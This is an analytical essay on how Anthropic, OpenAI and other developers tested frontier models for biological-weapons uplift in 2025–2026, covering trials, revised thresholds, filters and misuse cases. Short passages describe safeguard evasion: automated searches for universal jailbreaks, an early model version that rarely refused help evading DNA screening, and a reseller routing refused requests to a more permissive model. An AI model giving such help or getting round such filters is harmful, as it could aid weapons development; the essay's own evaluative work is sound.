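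Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence on misuse, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI's claims were dubious. On theft, Stein-Perlman found that the companies either did not claim to be secure against criminal hackers or made claims that were hard to believe. The companies had stopped making a claim their tests did not support, but several had replaced it with one that outsiders couldn't check.

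None of this shows that laboratories stopped trying to find out whether their models were above the threshold. Anthropic kept trying for months after it switched on the stronger protections. In February 2026, it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large wet-lab trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because "more powerful models are available by the time" such trials are completed.

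Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gave a similar account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post stating personal views. More than nine months after the company activated its protections, and despite the trial, Karnofsky wrote that "we still lack compelling evidence" that the risk was high. For that period, it is more accurate to say that Anthropic tried to settle the question and failed. In September 2026, Anthropic said it may spend less time on the question where protections are already in place, which is closer to what critics allege.

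### Whether the results still matter

In a comment below the June post, Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on companies' safeguards or releases. Opus 4 is a strong counterexample because Anthropic had strengthened that model's protections a few weeks earlier on the basis of inconclusive tests. Karnofsky says Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy much like its old one. The prospect of crossing a threshold made researchers, engineers and customer-facing staff work on the same problem, though many of them had other priorities.

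Karnofsky also describes a disadvantage of giving tests such power. Under the old policy, crossing the next weapons threshold would probably have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, because the company could not have built the required protections in time. Anthropic also judged for itself whether its models had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky, who worked on the policy full-time, felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

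The 2026 policy dropped the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk reports easier to write, because an unwelcome conclusion will no longer have such drastic consequences. A bad result also does less to constrain a release. To find out whether results still matter, one therefore has to look at each company's decisions, especially at the higher thresholds, where the company does not already assume that the model is dangerous.

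### Skipped trials

The most direct accusation of 2026 concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. On the forum LessWrong, Parv Mahajan objected to how Anthropic had assessed the model's chemical and biological risks. By Mahajan's account, Opus 5 roughly matched or beat Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's most capable models, on nearly every automated test. Anthropic did not run uplift studies or other tests that need a lot of human work, because it did not have time.

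Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, reasoning that it was a weaker model in general and that an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic was too confident in it. A model can be weaker at most things and better at biology, particularly if its developer has given it extra biology training, as Mahajan believed Anthropic had. If the automated tests no longer separated the two models, the human tests might not have separated them either. "You don't just get to not run them and guess!" Mahajan wrote. Mahajan proposed a quick human test on which Mythos 5 ought to do much better, to check whether the assumed gap was real.

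Anthropic again relied heavily on people to test Mythos 5.1, which was released later. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but objected that the judgement depended on too few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside group to check the result, though the company had done so for some other risks. The experts' red-teaming disproves the claim that Anthropic had stopped testing, but not the claim that it was running fewer uplift trials.

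The reports from later in 2026 differ. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing power. OODA Loop's *All it will take is one screw up*, a summary of a newspaper report, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were increasing their work on biological testing and safeguards. Both could be true, because a laboratory can run many more automated tests while running fewer trials with people.

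To show a decline in trials, critics would also need to know how many were run earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed only one human uplift trial, Anthropic's Opus 4 planning study, in its July 2025 comparison of seven developers. On that count, the other six (DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) had no trials to drop.

But the count is too low. It leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 trial of January 2024, and Anthropic's small wet-lab pilot and earlier planning trial with Sonnet 3.7. The Institute may have omitted these because it counted only trials of each company's latest models. Because it counted by developer, it also left out independent work such as RAND's. A single count can't show a trend, and it gives a trial with eight people per group the same weight as one with eighty. A better measure would list every trial by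 date, size and model, and compare the total with the number of major releases.

### Developers with little to drop

Stein-Perlman made the broadest accusation, writing in August 2025 that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "doing basically nothing on safety". This covers all safety work, not just biological testing. The same post contains a partial exception for xAI, which had announced that month that Grok 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and needed safeguards. But xAI had already released the model to the public in July.

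The zeros in the Future of Life Institute's comparison are consistent with the accusation but do not prove it, because they cover only human trials. A developer with a zero may still have run question sets or hired experts to probe its model. Checking what each company had published by the day it released a model would settle the matter. Accusing a company that never tested of having stopped makes a long-standing gap look like a recent cutback, though the gap can still be dangerous, especially for open-weight models.

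### Is it worth proving the danger again?

Laboratories have a good reply to several of these complaints, which is that a trial has little practical value when no likely result would change the company's decision. Suppose a company already assumes that its model could help a novice, and has filters on the model and strong protection for the weights. A reliable wet-lab trial would be slow and expensive. If it found a large uplift, the company would keep its existing protections. If it found none, a cautious company would probably keep them anyway, since the result would apply to an older model and the trial might have missed a moderate effect. The company could instead pay specialists to look for ways past the filters, and fix the ones they found.

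Karnofsky makes this argument about safety policies in general. He says companies should seek the greatest reduction in risk for a given burden on the business, because requirements that take a lot of work for a modest benefit use up the time of the people who care most about safety. Anthropic's wet-lab trial also supports the reply, since it was large and expensive but left the company about as uncertain as before.

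The counter-reply is that a company needs to know how dangerous a model is to decide how strong the safeguards should be. In an invented example, a thousand people attempt an attack, and filters prevent 99% of them from getting useful help from the model. Without help, 0.1% would succeed. If the model's help raises the success rate to 0.5%, it would add four successes without the filters and 0.04 with them. If its help raises the rate to 20%, it would add 199 successes without the filters and about two with them. Even with the same filters, the model adds about fifty times as many successes in the second case. A company that knows only that its model is "above the threshold" can't tell which case it is in.

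Safeguards can also be too strong. Filters that block most questions about biology hinder medical researchers, and a company needs some estimate of the danger to decide whether the filters are justified. Karnofsky, who helped Anthropic build its protections against chemical and biological misuse, is "pretty uncertain" that they were worth all the effort.

Adding safeguards as a precaution also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would convince governments and rival companies to act, but it now says its own uncertainty makes a weak case. Its safeguards protect only its own models, and an attacker blocked by them can use a model from a company that has none.

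The laboratories' reply is strongest on whether a model that already has safeguards is above the threshold, and much weaker on how far above it the model is. A good uplift trial would answer both questions. A laboratory that skips the trial because it has already conceded that the model is above the threshold also gives up its best chance of finding out by how much.

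## What does Anthropic's record show?

Anthropic published results from controlled biology trials in November 2025 and April 2026. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists uplift trials among the company's methods but gives no results from any. Anthropic kept testing over those ten months, but it also rewrote its safety policy, reworded its higher biological threshold and began to rely more on filters.

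The table compares three of its system cards from that period.

| Kind of test | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with a control group | 10 people with the model, 11 without | 12 people with the model, 6 without | No result |
| Planning exercise without a control group | None | 10 biologists using the model | 5 biologists paired with AI specialists |
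| Expert red teaming | 1 specialist, plus a US government team | More than a dozen specialists | Specialist panels, plus Anthropic's own science fellows |
| Long virology tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DNA screening test | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic plans to retire it |
| General biology question sets | Yes | No | No |
| Computational biology tasks | Yes | No | No |
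| Biological design and prediction tasks | None | 1 | 2 |

In April, Anthropic explained why it had dropped several tests. It had left out those that Opus 4.5 already saturated, replaced a set of creative biology questions with expert red teaming, and withdrawn some computational tasks because of problems with their wording and scoring. It said the withdrawn tests had played "only a very limited role" in earlier assessments. That is true of the creative questions, which Anthropic had always treated as a weak signal, but it is harder to accept for the computational tasks. In November, Anthropic had named them as one of two tests on which Opus 4.5 stayed below the level for concern, and the model had already passed the lower limit on three of the six tasks.

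### A near miss for Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with the ASL-3 protections it had first applied, as a precaution, to Opus 4. Whether the new model needed the next level of protection depended on a threshold called CBRN-4, the predecessor of CB-2. CBRN-4 covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

Deloitte designed the main test, a trial with 21 biologists who held doctorates or had equivalent training. They had four days to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology. Ten could use a version of Opus 4.5 without its refusal training, and the other eleven, the control group, had only the internet. The grading rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the procedure fail. Before the trial, Anthropic registered that it would treat either of two results as an important signal: an average score more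 than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average.

| Model | Average score | Ratio to internet only | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Anthropic's mark | | Above 2 | Below 4.5 |

The participants in the Opus 4 trial had only two days, so Anthropic compared each assisted group with the control group from its own trial. For Opus 4.5, the ratio implies that the control group averaged about 34%. If the assisted group had averaged one percentage point more, the ratio would have reached 2. With groups this small, chance could easily account for a one-point difference. The model missed the other mark by more.

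Six months earlier, Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.53 was too close to its 2.8-fold line and had given Opus 4 stronger protections. Opus 4.5 came even closer to its mark, but this time Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic argued that its marks were "highly conservative", because one critical failure would probably ruin a procedure and the average plan contained almost six. This is a good reason to doubt that any of the plans would have worked, but it also suggests that Anthropic had set the marks too low, and the company made the argument in the same document that reported the close result. Crossing the two thresholds had very different consequences. Anthropic had the ASL-3 protections ready for Opus 4, but by Karnofsky's account, crossing the next threshold would probably have forced a pause or a slowdown.

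Anthropic was also inconsistent about how sure it was. In one part of the card it judged current models to be "significantly far away from the CBRN-4 threshold", and in another it called the conclusion "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like". The second statement fits the evidence better. A biosecurity specialist who spent two days with the model found that, unlike earlier models, it had some creative and credible ideas for enhanced threats. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning. It also attributed much of its uncertainty to its limited knowledge of state weapons programmes. Some of that information is secret, and a better trial would not have provided it.

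### The February 2026 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions required Anthropic to decide which AI Safety Level each model needed, so tests mattered mainly for determining whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The new policy still sets thresholds and requires Anthropic to say whether a model has crossed them. But the central document is now a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models together and estimates the risk that remains once safeguards are working. A new model's system card explains how that model changes the estimate.

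Anthropic said in April that where safeguards already keep the risk low, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". It also stopped committing to particular tests, writing that it could not yet "give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

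Fixed thresholds have drawbacks. A company can choose a bad one, and the Opus 4.5 trial showed that it can then explain away the result. But readers could follow that explanation only because Anthropic had registered the thresholds beforehand. Without them, outsiders have to judge the reasoning of an entire risk report, and the public versions have redactions. The reporting schedule also leaves gaps. The risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 covers its models as of 15 July, nine days before the company released Claude Opus 5.

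Crossing the higher threshold would now require much less of Anthropic. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of biological work, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers about them. It recommends that all developers make theft and misuse difficult even for well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean security that could resist most operations by state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other companies don't.

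### Two trials with Mythos Preview

The first system card under the new policy was for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The company ran two biology exercises that it called uplift trials, both with PhD biologists who had no background in weapons or defence.

The virology trial repeated the task from the Opus 4.5 trial. Participants had 16 working hours over three days. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had a helpful-only Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times as an agent, with no biologist involved.

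| Who wrote the procedure | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's new mark | Below 1.8 |

Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than the control group. That is a strong finding for a trial this small, because with twelve people in one group and six in the other, a difference must be very large, about 1.5 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best one had two critical failures.

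Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist. Its unaided attempts scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who used it. The biologists' training seems to have added little to the written result, so someone with less training might have done nearly as well using the model, though the trial didn't include anyone like that.

Between November and April, Anthropic also lowered its threshold for an important signal from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, and it stopped using the ratio. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the November threshold. Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise its thresholds, and it justified the lower one on the grounds that the task involved a known, published procedure. The lower threshold is also closer to what an attacker would need, since a plan with four critical failures would not work.

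The gap between 4.3 and 4.5 is too small to mean much. Biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than those with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests how much results can vary between groups and trial conditions. The published figure for Opus 4.5 also changed, from 5.8 in November to 5.6 in April.

Anthropic also changed which threshold the trial informed, which was less visible but mattered more. In November, it had used the trial as evidence about its higher threshold. In April, it listed the trial under known weapons, which belong to the lower threshold, CB-1. Anthropic was already applying CB-1 protections to its strongest models as a precaution, so a high score would no longer have led to a new level of protection.

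Anthropic used its other exercise for evidence about novel weapons. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have been concerned if the graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, with results clearly different from those of earlier models. No plan met that description, and the graders found technical gaps even in the best ones.

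Anthropic describes no control group for this exercise, so it was not an uplift trial in the usual sense. The results suggest that ten capable biologists could not turn the model's help into a workable plan in two working days, but they don't show how much worse the biologists would have done without it.

More than a dozen specialists also tested Mythos Preview and rated its uplift on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Most of the specialists arrived at plans with only narrow gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies the ability people already have, which fits the results. But Anthropic also assumes that experts can find credible routes to catastrophe without AI, so the specialists' success is weak evidence of what the model added.

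Anthropic admitted that its conclusions "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". Its policy now let it rely more on those judgements, and it was also about to change its definition of CB-2.

### Did Anthropic clarify CB-2 or raise the bar?

Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. The table compares the February wording with the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

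| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" people make and use a weapon | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that now holds back novel weapons |
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
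| Point of comparison | None given | A team that would otherwise, for example with only the best AI of 2023, have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |

Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", and there is good evidence that it was. In the April card, Anthropic had already said that it measured models against continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably rewrite the threshold to match. The new definition also resembles older language in Anthropic's policy, which described helping newly qualified biologists approach the level of a world-class state programme. Part of the threshold also became stricter for Anthropic, because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to count.

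The other reading is that Anthropic raised the threshold when its models reached it. The company conceded in April that under "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the relevant attackers by making them more productive in general. That help could have been enough to put those models over the threshold in the February text. It does not meet the July threshold, however much faster a competent team works, as long as the team still needs its leading specialist. Speed matters for a real weapons programme, which may have the specialists but not the time. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview could accelerate attackers who already had expertise.

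Both readings are partly correct, because Anthropic changed its written promise but hardly changed the standard it used in its tests. Some revision made sense, since a threshold that every modern model crosses can't help decide which ones need extra protection. But Anthropic could have kept a separate threshold for acceleration, and chose not to.

### The Mythos 5.1 card

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has strict biology filters. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. Anthropic decided that the model fell below CB-2.

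The automated tests did little to settle that. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark, but Mythos Preview had already scored 0.81 and 0.94 in April. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average and almost the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5. These tests concern known weapons, and Anthropic concluded from them only that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

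Anthropic was more definite in the summary of the same card, where it wrote that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, it wrote that it is hard to be fully confident and that it treats its models as past CB-1 to be conservative. In August, it had also told users that its assessments "show that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The published evidence best supports reading these statements as a precaution, rather than as a proven danger or an open question.

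Anthropic plans to retire its DNA screening test, which asks a model to design DNA that would work in a laboratory and also pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The company doubts that a good score means a design would work, because the automatic marking can accept useless designs and reject valid ones. The threshold for this test had also become harder to reach. In November 2025, a model could reach it by succeeding with one target out of ten, but by September 2026 even the "low concern" level required all ten. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one target. If the marking is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, the company is right to drop the test, but it has not named a replacement.

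For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated tasks it developed with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model studies laboratory measurements of short genetic sequences, predicts how other sequences will perform and designs better ones. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of those people on design and above the 90th on prediction. In the second task, Mythos 5.1 predicted whether modified versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, and did better than a specialised protein model used in a simple way. Anthropic calls these abilities necessary but far from sufficient for designing a novel agent.

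The judgement on CB-2 therefore depended mostly on people's assessments. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or worse. Under the thresholds Anthropic set in April, a median of 2 is a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability. A signal of CB-2 would require at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them, to give a 4. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

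A planning exercise suggested the opposite. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours to develop a plan for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had "largely" overcome the gap in expertise.

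This comes close to the question in the new CB-2 definition, which is whether a model can stand in for a scarce specialist. On this task, the model very nearly did. But the exercise had only five teams, the specialists were not necessarily world leaders, and the task was defensive and done on paper. Every team had the model, so the results can't show how the generalists would have done without it. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but their impressions can't replace a control group.

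Anthropic's card reports no uplift trial with a control group. It lists "expert red teaming and uplift trials" as a single method, describes panels of experts and non-experts who probed the model and scored its uplift, and mentions uplift trials again in its conclusions. But it gives no group sizes and no comparison of scores with and without the model. Either Anthropic ran a controlled trial and did not publish the result, or it now uses "uplift trial" for sessions in which people rate the help they got.

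Without such a trial, the finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends on faults that its testers noticed. They found that it seldom had original ideas, endorsed weak plans until someone challenged it, misreported some published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates. Users with relevant expertise caught these errors more often than other users. These faults are good reasons to think the model cannot replace a leading specialist. However, the testers mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects the faults were worse in that version than in the released one. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence.

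A different verdict might have changed little, because Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 the wider biology restrictions that its policy calls for at CB-2.

### Which models can skip the trials?

Anthropic's September card includes an exemption that is absent from the equivalent passage in the April card. For individual models "which do not push the frontier", Anthropic "may omit some high-effort forms of investigation, such as uplift trials", because it considers such investigations "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment".

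The exemption does not obviously cover Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic introduced as its most capable model and said advanced the frontier in several fields. The company saw only modest gains in biology, so it might argue that the model did not advance the frontier there, but it did not make that argument.

Claude Opus 5 fits the exemption's wording better, since Anthropic did not consider it an overall advance on Fable 5. But Mahajan reported that the human tests were missing because of a lack of time. The exemption's reason is that a trial would be uninformative, and a lack of time does not show that.

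Later results support Mahajan's worry that overall ability is a poor guide to biological ability. In September, Anthropic called Opus 5 "the previous best model" on the genetic sequence task, ahead of Mythos 5. Opus 5 also scored higher than Mythos 5 on the older version of the Virology Capabilities Test (0.59 to 0.56), but lower on the updated version (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful. If that is right, the test provides no evidence that Opus 5 is the safer model, and a comparison using people would have been more useful than usual.

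When Fable 5's filters block a biology question, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has weaker biology restrictions, on the grounds that Opus 5 "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". Fable 5's protection therefore depends partly on an assessment of Opus 5 that Anthropic made without human trials.

For Claude Sonnet 5, the September card gives results on the genetic sequence task but none from a human trial.

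### An outside check on the Mythos 5.1 judgement

In September 2026, outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but they objected that the verdict depended on very few experts, including only three for chemistry. They also doubted that this kind of testing could keep up as models improve faster and companies have less time before each release, and they wanted new automated tests for CB-2.

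The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's best performance on the genetic sequence task. People had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computer time and a limit of one million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources, but those prices give a ratio of between six and fifteen. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but the reviewers are right that a score under a tight limit may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could get.

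Anthropic's results give this some support. In another version of the task, it gave Mythos 5.1 two million tokens and 24 hours, and showed it eight graded attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anthropic changed the budget and the information together, so it is unclear which helped. A higher score would not have decided Anthropic's verdict, because the company treats the task as an early indicator and based its verdict on weaknesses in judgement and originality.

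The reviewers were most concerned that no third party seemed to have checked the biological conclusion, although outside groups had tested the model for some other risks. They proposed giving the unpublished data to an independent assessor. SecureBio had received such data for one of Anthropic's risk reports. The earlier cards described more outside involvement. In November 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing Opus 4.5 for biological risks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government bodies, for tests that covered biology.

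The September card partly addresses these criticisms. Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone", even for researchers with long experience of AI. It also says in general terms that external evaluators contribute to its risk decisions. Outside experts took part in the red teaming, and outside firms helped to run and grade several tests. But the people who supply ratings or grades are not checking whether Anthropic drew the right conclusion from them.

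### Narrower filters, and what users did

As the tests became harder to interpret, the safety argument relied more on filters. Anthropic was able to release Fable 5 weeks or months sooner by using less precise filters instead of waiting for better ones. On 7 August 2026, it announced an update that reduced blocked biology requests by about 85% in its own testing. The company had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts and retrained the filter on new examples.

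People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and most school biology. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. The 85% figure measures the drop in interruptions, not how often the filter misses a dangerous request. Anthropic says it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often it does.

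A month later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company banned the accounts and withheld the names, countries and institutions involved. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, since the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines, and it did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. The headline of CBS News' report, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), could suggest a weapons plot, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

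None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. In one, the filters kept a researcher on Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks, and the company estimated that Claude had provided mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. In another, an illicit service gave scientists access to Claude and used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operator, who returned within days. A customer of a different reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire research grant application in about an hour.

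In the two remaining cases, Claude's filters barely interfered. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were professionals studying new compounds, which is the kind of work CB-2 is supposed to cover. A model that Anthropic places below CB-2 may have no filter against such work, so placing one there by mistake would leave skilled users largely unrestricted.

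The cases also provide evidence, which laboratory tests can't, that scientists in state-backed programmes want this help and will hide who they are to get it. The cases include only people Anthropic caught, and they don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

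Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably tell good intentions from bad in advanced biology, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it trusts. The five cases show how difficult it will be to choose those users. Several of the scientists had credible institutional backing, some had disguised their location, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. If someone like that passed the vetting for Mythos 5.1, they would have the stronger model and looser filters, and Anthropic would be relying on its own judgement that the model cannot replace a leading weapons specialist.

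## What does OpenAI's record show?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results from ten automated biological tests but no new trial with people. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had reported such a trial, in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests.

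Part of the explanation is OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised that precaution as an example for other developers. Once OpenAI assumes that a model could help a novice, a trial with novices can lower the rating but not raise it.

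### How the High rating spread

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in August 2025, though it described the model as near the threshold. It also ran its biological tests on GPT-5's Pro version because that version uses more computing power for each answer, which can raise scores. Testing the strongest version on sale made sense because an attacker can choose to use it. But OpenAI did not always do this, and critics complained that the system card for GPT-5.4 left out the Pro version.

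OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a full set of pre-release tests and extra red teaming for advanced biology. Its introduction mentions no trial with a control group. OpenAI generally treated the GPT-5.5 results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the difference between the two models could affect the risk or the safeguards.

OpenAI then gave the rating to cheaper and faster models. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* applied it to an Instant model for the first time. In August 2026, OpenAI also applied it to the models it was introducing in ChatGPT, including the new default for free users. The rating once marked a product as unusually capable, but it now covers so many of OpenAI's models that it no longer helps tell them apart.

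### Four tests that can't change the rating

OpenAI works on the assumption that one of a novice's main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on four question sets that test those abilities. The company based its marks on the scores of human experts.

| Question set | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct | OpenAI's mark |
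|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the mark and kept the High rating as a precaution. Astra passed one of the three, the tacit knowledge test, only because OpenAI gave it credit for 16 of the 60 questions that it refused or answered only in part. That credit raised its score from 63.3%, well below the mark, to 90%.

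Counting refusals as correct is cautious because it gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge. But Astra refused more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributed the largest jumps in its scores mostly to safety training. The scores therefore combine the model's knowledge with its tendency to refuse, which a safety assessment needs to separate. Testing a helpful-only version would separate them better. OpenAI used one for most of its tests of more advanced abilities, where a high score could still have changed the rating.

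The company is also considering retiring the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, because models may have saturated both. That would leave the virology questions, on which Astra scored about twice as high as specialists, and ProtocolQA, on which its unadjusted score is slightly below the median scientist's 42%. The scores alone don't show whether the ProtocolQA result reflects a real gap in practical knowledge or a quirk of the questions.

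OpenAI has left open the possibility of lowering the rating, writing that further wet-lab uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". In June 2025, it had said it was investing in such studies with novices. The GPT-6 Astra card cites earlier wet-lab studies as part of the evidence, but its biological section gives no results from them.

### Testing the safeguards instead

OpenAI has extensively tested the safeguards that a High rating requires. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes the most intensive safeguard testing the company had done for any release up to then. The testing included more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects.

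Outside testers also found a problem that OpenAI fixed before a launch. The company gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before releasing the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models refuse requests for help evading DNA screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

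The filters blocked every request on this test throughout, so ordinary users were never exposed to the gap. It still mattered because someone might get round the filters, and because OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. This is the clearest public example from these releases of a biological test leading OpenAI to change a model. The test measured the model's willingness to help, not its ability.

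### How close is Critical?

Once a model is assumed to have reached High, the open question is whether it has also reached Critical, the next threshold in OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, a model reaches Critical in biology if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or complete the whole engineering cycle for a threat without human intervention.

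OpenAI decided that Astra had reached Critical in computer security, a rating that required safeguards under its framework even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use, and paused any internal work that did not comply. It still released Astra, with stronger protections. A Critical rating in biology would probably have serious consequences too, but OpenAI's policy would not necessarily prevent the model's release.

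For biology, the company used four tests of prediction. It chose harmless subjects or data from experiments that researchers had already completed.

| What the model has to predict | GPT-6 Astra's best score | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene therapy virus will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| How small changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well viruses enter host cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
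| How viruses that infect bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

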